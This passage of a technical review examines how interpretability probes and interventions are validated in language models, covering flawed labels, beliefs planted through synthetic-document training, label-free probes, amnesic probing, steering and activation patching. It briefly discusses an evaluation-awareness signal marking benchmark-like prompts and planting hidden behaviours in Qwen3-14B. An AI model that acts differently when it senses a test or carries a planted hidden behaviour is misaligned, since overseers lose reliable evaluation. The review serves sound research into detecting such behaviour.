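The probes may predict the label poorly because they miss evaluation awareness or because the label is flawed. In the later training, the researchers kept benchmark prompts on which the sign had appeared and real user requests on which it hadn't, and reinforced both patterns. The sign may therefore partly indicate that a prompt looks like a benchmark question. It appeared in 99.7% of responses to MMLU questions without any mention of an evaluation. Across prompts, it correlated positively with the original model's comments about test-like questions (rank correlation 0.42), but slightly negatively with comments about a request being designed to test the model's behaviour (−0.09). A probe that accurately detected suspicion about a request's purpose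 could thus score badly against this label.

### Planted and learned knowledge

Donnelly and colleagues applied probes from the original model to the retrained one, which works only if retraining preserves the directions that the probes read. Evidence from other models suggests that retraining may not preserve them. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) studied the usual shortcut for planting beliefs, which is to train a finished assistant model on synthetic documents. They found that this can blur the distinction between real and invented things that the documents never mention.

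For example, the unmodified Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real. After the shortcut had planted a hidden behaviour involving other invented entities, the figure rose to 53%. Truth probes fitted on the unmodified model also performed worse on the retrained models. Their AUROC for separating statements about real entities from statements about fictional ones fell from 0.84 to an average of 0.65.

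The researchers proposed a method called grafting to reduce the damage. It has three steps:

1. Train on the synthetic documents starting from the base model, before anyone has turned it into an assistant.
2. Record how the weights change.
3. Add the same change to the weights of the finished assistant.

Belief in the planted entities was as strong in the grafted models as in models trained by the shortcut, but the probes kept more of their accuracy on the grafted models, with an average AUROC of 0.75. The Tyrell Corporation's estimated chance of being real was 18%.

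Neither method by itself shows whether a planted belief resembles one learned in pretraining. For a closer comparison, Nutter and colleagues continued pretraining a base model with synthetic documents added, then trained it as an assistant on 200,000 examples. They compared it with a grafted model, a model trained by the shortcut and a control that never saw the documents. All but the control gave the planted entities a 94% to 95% chance of being real, so a simple test of the planted belief would not have distinguished them. They differed on other made-up entities. The model that saw the documents before assistant training rated these only about 5 percentage points more likely to be real than the control did. The grafted model gave them a 50% chance of being real and the shortcut model 61%, both well above the control.

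The order of training therefore affects the distinction that truth probes try to detect, even when the planted belief is equally strong. If a probe fails on a model trained by the shortcut, the planting may have damaged the representation that the probe needs. A probe that succeeds might be detecting artefacts of that training instead of the knowledge, since earlier studies cited by Nutter and colleagues found that interpretability methods can detect such artefacts. The comparison with pretraining covers one planted behaviour in one model, and its assistant training was a small fraction of what commercial developers use, so it can't show how large the difference would be elsewhere. It still gives researchers a reason to test a probe on several kinds of planted model before relying on it.

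### Records of the training data

Researchers can also leave the model unmodified and check its training data. This addresses the problem with the Bissau statement, where nobody knows whether the model had any chance to learn the fact. *LUMOS* uses OLMo 2, a family of models with a public training corpus, and sorts multiple-choice questions into three groups by exposure. The first group concerns entities that appear often in the corpus, the second concerns entities that appear exactly once, and the third concerns events after the models' release. The researchers removed from the third group every question that any of three OLMo 2 models answered correctly at least once when asked without options.

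The study's main claim is that the 7-billion-parameter model encodes rare facts with 84% separability but answers only 54% of the questions correctly. These numbers aren't comparable. The 84% is the average probability that a probe assigned to correct answers. It excludes incorrect answers, so a useless probe that assigned 0.84 to every answer would get the same result. The 54% is the share of four-option questions the model answered correctly, where guessing would give 25%.

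A fairer comparison is available in the same study. A second classifier on the model's activations scores all four options and picks the highest, so its accuracy is on the same scale as the model's. These are the results for the smallest model:

| Questions | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent entities | 86.5% | 90.8% |
| Entities that appear once | 53.6% | 75.7% |
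| Later events, from Wikipedia | 32.9% | 52.9% |
| Later events, from a news quiz | 33.9% | 34.6% |

The classifier leads by 22 points on rare entities and by 20 points on later events from Wikipedia. The model can't have read about those events, so hidden knowledge can't explain the lead there. That lead may come from options that are implausible in themselves or from patterns in how the correct ones are written. The lead on rare entities could have the same source, so it isn't clear evidence of hidden knowledge. The classifier has almost no lead on the news quiz, so the effect seems to depend on how the questions were made.

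The scoring also puts the model at a disadvantage. Its accuracy is averaged over one default answer and ten random samples, while the classifier makes a single choice. On rare entities, the model's most common answer made up only 74% of its samples, so using that answer each time might have raised its accuracy. A comparison of seen and unseen facts would be better evidence if the questions were written the same way and the model and classifier were scored the same way.

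Training records also have limits. *LUMOS* counts exposure by matching exact strings, which can miss paraphrases, and finding an entity's name doesn't establish that the model learned the fact in the question. The records help to select questions on which a claim about the model's knowledge is plausible, but they don't label answers as correct, so the classifier is still trained and graded with the answer key.

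### Probes trained without labels

If labels cause the coupling, an obvious response is to train probes without them. The best-known attempt is Burns and colleagues' Contrast-Consistent Search, which trains a probe only to be consistent and confident. For example, one copy of the question "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?" is followed by "yes" and another by "no". If the probe gives the two versions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, they add up to 1.1 instead of 1, and the squared difference adds 0.01 to the loss. The square of the smaller probability adds another 0.04, as a penalty for low confidence. The loss is zero only when one version gets 1 and the other gets 0.

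The loss is equally low if the probe gives 1 to "no" and 0 to "yes". For *n* questions, there are 2ⁿ ways to assign 1 to one version of each question and 0 to the other, and all have zero loss. A linear probe can't produce every pattern, but it can produce any that follows a suitable direction in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues objected in 2023 that the method therefore finds whatever feature is most prominent, which need not be what the model knows. Levinstein and Herrmann's probe that learned to detect the word "not" fits this description.

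The quirky models give the objection some support. On the hard test, where the probe trained only on Alice's easy questions, Contrast-Consistent Search recovered 54% of the gap, compared with 75% for the best supervised probe. Training without labels should let researchers use all the questions, including hard ones that nobody can verify. When Mallen and colleagues did that, the recovered share fell to 15%. For Mistral 7B, it fell from 67% to −1% when they used varied templates instead of one. More varied data may make features other than truth more prominent, but the experiment didn't identify what the probes had found.

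Some evidence also favours the method. When a consistency-trained probe did well on Alice's easy questions, it usually did well on Bob's hard ones too, and it rarely switched to following the model's output. Supervised probes generalised less predictably. Mallen and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from the kind of direction the method tends to find, not from the absence of labels, and they suggest building the same tendency into a supervised probe.

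In practice, label-free methods still use some labels. Because the loss doesn't distinguish "true" from "false", researchers usually choose the direction's sign by checking it against labelled examples. This choice alone can make random directions look informative, so Mallen and colleagues included random probes, with signs chosen the same way, as a baseline. *How well do truth probes generalise?* also used labels to reduce multiple-choice questions to one true and one false answer each.

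Researchers then grade the trained probe against an answer key. Training without labels keeps annotators' errors out of the probe's weights, but the probe's score still depends on those errors and on the model's false beliefs.

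## Causal interventions as a test of what the model uses

Researchers need an answer key to grade a probe, but they don't need one to find out whether a model uses some information. They can change an activation while the model is running and compare the output with what the model produces without the change. This comparison works even if both outputs are wrong.

### Decodable properties that a task doesn't need

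Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, gave a good reason to run such tests by showing that a probe can recover information a model doesn't need for its task. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One network was trained only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help it with the task. A probe still recovered tense from that network's activations with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of this information seems to have come from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. In a separate comparison, starting from random word vectors lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%, where guessing would give 50%.

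They then built an artificial task. Each item is a pair of strings made from the letters a, b and c, and the correct answer is "entailed" if both strings start with the same letter. The pair (b, ba) is entailed, for example, and (b, ab) isn't. A probe has to predict whether a string contains a c, which the network never needs to know. The researchers made four versions of the training data:

| Version | Where they inserted c | Does c reveal the answer? |
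|---|---|---|
| Noise | a random half of the strings | no |
| Uncorrelated | first strings that start with a | not by itself |
| Partial | all strings that start with a | in part |
| Full | both strings of every entailed pair | yes |

The probe scored well above chance in all four versions, including the one where c was random noise. Smaller networks solved the task about as well, but the probe was less accurate on them. A network with spare capacity may therefore retain details of its input that the task doesn't require.

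### Removing a property

Amnesic probing tests use by deleting a property from the activations. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied it to BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. The method has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the property, such as part of speech.
2. Remove what the probe uses. For a single direction *w*, this means replacing each activation *h* with h − ((w·h)/(w·w))w, which has no component along *w*.
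3. Train a new probe on the altered activations and remove its directions too. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the model and see how its predictions change.

Removing directions can damage a model regardless of what they represent, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows the results for BERT's last layer. Before any removal, the model predicted about 94% of words correctly, because the input in this version of the test included the word to be predicted.

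| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
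| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet removing that information did not reduce the model's accuracy. Removing the broad part of speech lowered the model's accuracy by 32 points, compared with about four for random directions, which is good evidence that the model uses it. The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker, because the intervention removed 738 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations. That destroys almost all the information in them, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage.

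A second control tests whether the method removed only the intended property. The researchers gave the correct labels back to the model as an extra input and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered fully for four properties and almost fully for the detailed part of speech, at 92.7%. It reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing that property had also removed other information.

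The results also depend on the setting. When the researchers hid the word BERT had to predict, as in its original training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for random removal. Phrase boundaries may therefore matter slightly in that setting.

### Steering along a probe direction

Steering adds information instead of deleting it. Researchers choose a direction *d*, often from a probe, and replace the activation *h* with

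h′ = h + αd

where α sets the strength. At the last layer, the effect on the logit margin is easy to calculate. If *u*_Yes and *u*_No are the model's fixed vectors for the two answers, and we ignore normalisation, the margin changes by

αd·(u_Yes − u_No)

This amount is the same for every item, so steering there works like moving the threshold between "Yes" and "No". Any direction that overlaps with *u*_Yes − *u*_No will change some answers if α is large enough, whatever else the direction represents. At earlier layers, the effect can vary between items because later layers process the altered activation.

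Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used steering to make models more truthful. They built 5,918 labelled question-answer pairs from the true and false answers in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained a separate probe on each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) in LLaMA-7B, an open-weight model. They used four-fifths of the pairs for training and the rest for validation. The best probe was 83.3% accurate. As described, they split the pairs at random, so different answers to the same question could appear in both sets.

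They then selected the heads whose probes had the highest validation accuracy and steered only those heads while the model wrote its answers. They used 81 TruthfulQA questions to choose the number of heads (48) and the steering strength. For the main evaluation, they split the benchmark in half, found the directions on one half and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves. They therefore never tested a direction on the questions used to find it, although the evaluation apparently included the 81 tuning questions.

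The main score is the share of answers judged truthful multiplied by the share judged informative, since a model could otherwise do well by always replying "I have no comment". Two fine-tuned language models made these judgements. The table shows LLaMA-7B's score with different steering directions, each at its best strength:

| Direction | Score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 30.5% |
| Random | 31.2% |
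| Contrast-Consistent Search | 33.4% |
| Probe weights | 34.8% |
| Difference between average activations for true and false answers | 42.3% |

The random direction had almost no effect, so the improvement depends on the chosen direction and not just on disturbing the model. Steering along the probe's weights had much less effect than steering along the difference between averages, so a direction that separates the labels well may not be good for steering. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, steering raised the score from 32.5% to 65.1%.

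### When the answer key scores the intervention

These results show that the model's answers depend on the steered activations. They don't establish that the direction represents truth, because the labels used to find the direction, the scores used to select the heads and the standard used to judge the outputs all came from TruthfulQA. Scoring an intervention by benchmark accuracy still relies on the benchmark's answer key.

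The earlier benchmark with 100 mislabelled "always" questions shows how this can mislead. Suppose the model answers all 1,000 questions correctly, and an intervention makes it answer "no" to every "always" question without changing its other answers. Its score rises from 90% to 100%, but its true accuracy falls from 100% to 90%. A random direction would be unlikely to have this effect, so the random control wouldn't expose the error. Testing on the other half of the benchmark wouldn't expose it either, because the same annotators labelled both halves.

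Li and colleagues reduced this problem by applying the TruthfulQA directions and settings to three other benchmarks without adjusting anything:

| Benchmark | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.6% | 51.3% |
| TriviaQA | 89.6% | 91.1% |
| MMLU | 35.7% | 40.2% |

Different people wrote these answer keys, so habits peculiar to TruthfulQA's annotators can't easily explain the gains. But the gains are only 1.5 to 4.7 points, and the comparison doesn't include a random direction as a control. Li and colleagues suggest that MMLU improved partly because its format resembles TruthfulQA's. GPT-4 wrote the false answers for the other two benchmarks, so the steering could have helped the model reject some feature of GPT-4's writing.

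### Outcomes that need no key

Researchers can avoid the answer key by measuring how much an intervention changes the model's output, rather than how accurate that output is. Elazar and colleagues calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities over all words moved and requires no list of correct words. Removing information about the broad part of speech gave a divergence of 3.21, compared with 0.36 for removing random directions. Removing information about where a phrase starts gave 0.01, the same as removing random directions.

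A large divergence shows that the output changed but not that it changed in the expected way. Truong describes a stricter requirement from Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), that researchers should predict which way the behaviour will change. If a model uses part-of-speech information, for instance, removing that information should make it confuse grammatical classes. Elazar and colleagues found such confusion, although they don't present it as a prediction. In one sentence, the model's output changed from "and" to "rotate". At the 12,700 positions they examined that called for a determiner, a conjunction or punctuation, the model predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times afterwards.

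Swapping activations between two inputs, often called activation patching, makes specific predictions easier. For the Danube question, the original passage gives the correct lengths of the two rivers, and a second version exchanges them. Researchers run the model on both versions, then run it on the original again while replacing one activation with the corresponding one from the second version. If that activation carries the comparison between the rivers, the margin should move towards its value for the second version. The share of the difference that the swap transfers is

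(m_swapped − m_original) / (m_second − m_original)

Suppose the margin is −0.8 on the original, −3.2 on the second version and −2.6 after the swap. The swap changes the margin by −1.8, which is 75% of the −2.4 difference between the two versions. The model answers "No" in all three cases, so its accuracy on the original question would show no effect. The test works even though the model's original answer is wrong.

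In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether further training had changed models' internal reasoning or only their written explanations. They used two-step questions such as "Who is the mother of the spouse of Hailey Bieber?", which a model can answer by first identifying the spouse, Justin Bieber. They replaced the activation for this intermediate answer with one from another question and counted how often the output changed. In the cases where the explanations had come to agree better with the probes, the swap changed 61.2% of outputs before the training and 64.5% after it. The similar rates suggest that the training mainly changed the explanations.

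Scoring this outcome doesn't require an answer key, but any change in the model's answer counts, including one caused by general damage to the model. A more demanding prediction would be that the model names the mother of the person whose activation replaced Justin Bieber's.

### Labels defined by an intervention

The effect of an intervention can also supply the labels for a probe. Hong and colleagues used this approach to test whether models follow their own written working in multiplication. They asked three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters to do long multiplication on two-digit numbers. For 39 × 44, the model writes the partial products 156 and 1,560, then their sum, 1,716.

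The researchers changed one partial product by a random amount between −9 and 9, excluding zero, and let the model write the sum again. If 156 becomes 159, for example, a model that adds the numbers on the page should write 1,719, while one that recalls the answer should still write 1,716. They did this separately for each partial product. They labelled an example 1 if the model wrote the correct sum of the altered numbers in either test, and 0 otherwise. They then trained a probe to predict this label from the activation just before the model writes the sum in its unaltered working.

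No answer key determines the label, but the probe might still detect whether the model is getting the problem right. The researchers checked this using the two groups in which following the working and being correct come apart. The table gives the probe's average scores:

| Model | Follows its working but gets a wrong answer | Doesn't follow its working but gets the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.595 | 0.496 |
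| Qwen3-8B | 0.585 | 0.340 |

A probe that detected only correctness would give the second group higher scores. The first group scored higher, which is good evidence that the probe detects something else, although the difference for Gemma is fairly small and a probe could still respond to both properties. The label also varies separately from accuracy. The larger Qwen3-14B answered more problems correctly than Qwen3-8B (80.5% against 76.3%) but followed an altered partial product less often (45.6% against 66.3%).

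The label isn't completely independent of arithmetic skill. A model that uses the altered number but adds incorrectly gets the label 0, as if it had recalled the answer. A second method, based on whether the model attends to the partial products while writing the sum, agreed with the altered-number test on only 65% to 78% of examples. Although an intervention defines the label, the probe's success shows only that the label is decodable. To show that the model uses the probe's direction, the researchers would have to intervene on that direction too.

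### A test on clinical triage

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether interventions could correct models' errors in medical triage. They gave models 400 patient messages and case descriptions, which physicians had labelled as hazards (144) or benign (256). Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, flagged 65 of the hazards, a sensitivity of 45.1%. A linear probe on its activations separated hazards from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has a 53-percentage-point gap between what it knows and what it does.

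They tried four kinds of intervention. Steerling-8B, a second model, routes its computation through named medical concepts, so they set the activations of hazard-related concepts directly. In Qwen, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an activation as a combination of many features, and fixed the 20 features most associated with hazards at their average levels in detected hazards. They also steered Qwen at two layers, using the difference between its average activations for detected and missed hazards. They call the first of these steering tests activation patching, but it adds a direction and doesn't swap activations between inputs.

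| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to high but normal values | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: hazard features fixed | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
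| Qwen: layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

Only strong steering corrected more cases than it spoiled. At strength 5, steering along the layer 23 direction corrected a net 10 cases, while steering along the random direction spoiled a net 6, so the choice of direction probably matters. The researchers ran out of computing time for a random control at strength 10. The comparison counts only hazards, so it doesn't show whether steering also made the model flag more benign cases.

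The 53-point gap comes from subtracting a sensitivity from an AUROC. The two aren't on the same scale, because only sensitivity depends on a threshold. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The model was right on 281 of the 400 cases (70.3%) and the probe on 96.3%, a gap of 26 points.

Part of the remaining gap comes from the program that read the model's replies. It searched for phrases such as "contact your provider" and missed "contact the patient's healthcare provider", even though the prompt described a care coordinator asking about a patient. A better program raised sensitivity from 45.1% to 72.9%, so about half of the 79 apparent misses were errors in reading the replies.

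Basu and colleagues argue that these errors affect steered and unsteered replies equally and so don't bias the estimated effects. But they used the same faulty classification to define the steering direction. If the model had described many of the "missed" hazards in the third person, the direction may partly represent a way of phrasing advice, and the program would count a change of phrasing as a correction. They also appear to have tested the direction on the same 144 hazards they used to calculate it.

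The probe's score may not reflect medical knowledge either. Half the cases were descriptions written by a physician, and 66% of these were hazards. The other half were real patient messages, and only 6% of these were hazards. A classifier that used only the source of each case would have an accuracy of 80% and an AUROC of 0.83. The probe already reached an AUROC of 0.96 at the earliest layer, where the model has done little processing, so word choice may explain much of its success. The interventions may have failed because the model's responses don't depend on its internal representation of hazards, or because the probe decodes something else.

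### How an intervention can mislead

An intervention can push activations outside their normal range, and the model's response is then weak evidence of how it ordinarily works. Li and colleagues shifted activations in each selected head by 15 to 20 standard deviations. Steering at this strength also raised LLaMA-7B's average loss on ordinary web text from 2.16 to 2.41. In one test on Steerling, Basu and colleagues set concepts to 1.0, although the highest natural value for any concept was 0.628. Even with values kept within the normal range, the intervention spoiled more detections than it corrected.

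A swap can also produce the predicted output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this can happen when only part of an activation is swapped, such as its component along one direction. For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is +1 or −1 depending on some property, but has no effect on the output. The second determines the output, but is always 0 on normal inputs. Two inputs that differ in the property then have the activations (−1, 0) and (1, 0).

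If researchers swap the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1), the first activation becomes (0, 1). The second number is no longer 0, so the output changes and the model seems to use the property. Replacing the whole activation would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged, so comparing the two swaps would reveal the problem in this example. Makelov and colleagues argue that researchers who use partial swaps need additional evidence that the chosen component is the one the model relies on, but they don't reject the method.

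The opposite error occurs when an intervention fails even though the model uses the information elsewhere. Later layers may recover what researchers removed. When Elazar and colleagues deleted the broad part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Their method removes only information that a linear probe can find, so the model could still use the same property in a nonlinear form.

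### What a null result permits

If an intervention has no effect, the direct conclusion is that this change, at this layer and strength, didn't alter this outcome. Ravichander and colleagues allow a stronger conclusion if researchers successfully suppress a property and the model still performs the task as well as before, namely that the model doesn't need the property for that task. The model may still use the property when it is available and rely on something else when it isn't. A drop in performance is weaker evidence that the model needs the property, since the drop may come from losing other information that the intervention removed.

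Researchers therefore have to check that the suppression worked, including at later layers and with more than one kind of probe. They also need an outcome measure that is sensitive to small effects, such as the logit margin, and a positive control, a case where the method should find an effect. In a study of networks during training, Truong added artificial signals of known size to learn how large a signal had to be for the analysis to detect it.

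The sparse autoencoder test on Qwen has no such control. None of the 144 hazard classifications changed after fixing the hazard features, doubling their strength, or fixing random features instead. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. The intervention may also have been too weak to affect any reply, or it may have changed the wording without triggering the program's keywords. We can conclude from this result that this way of steering doesn't correct the model's triage, but not that the model doesn't use the information in those features.
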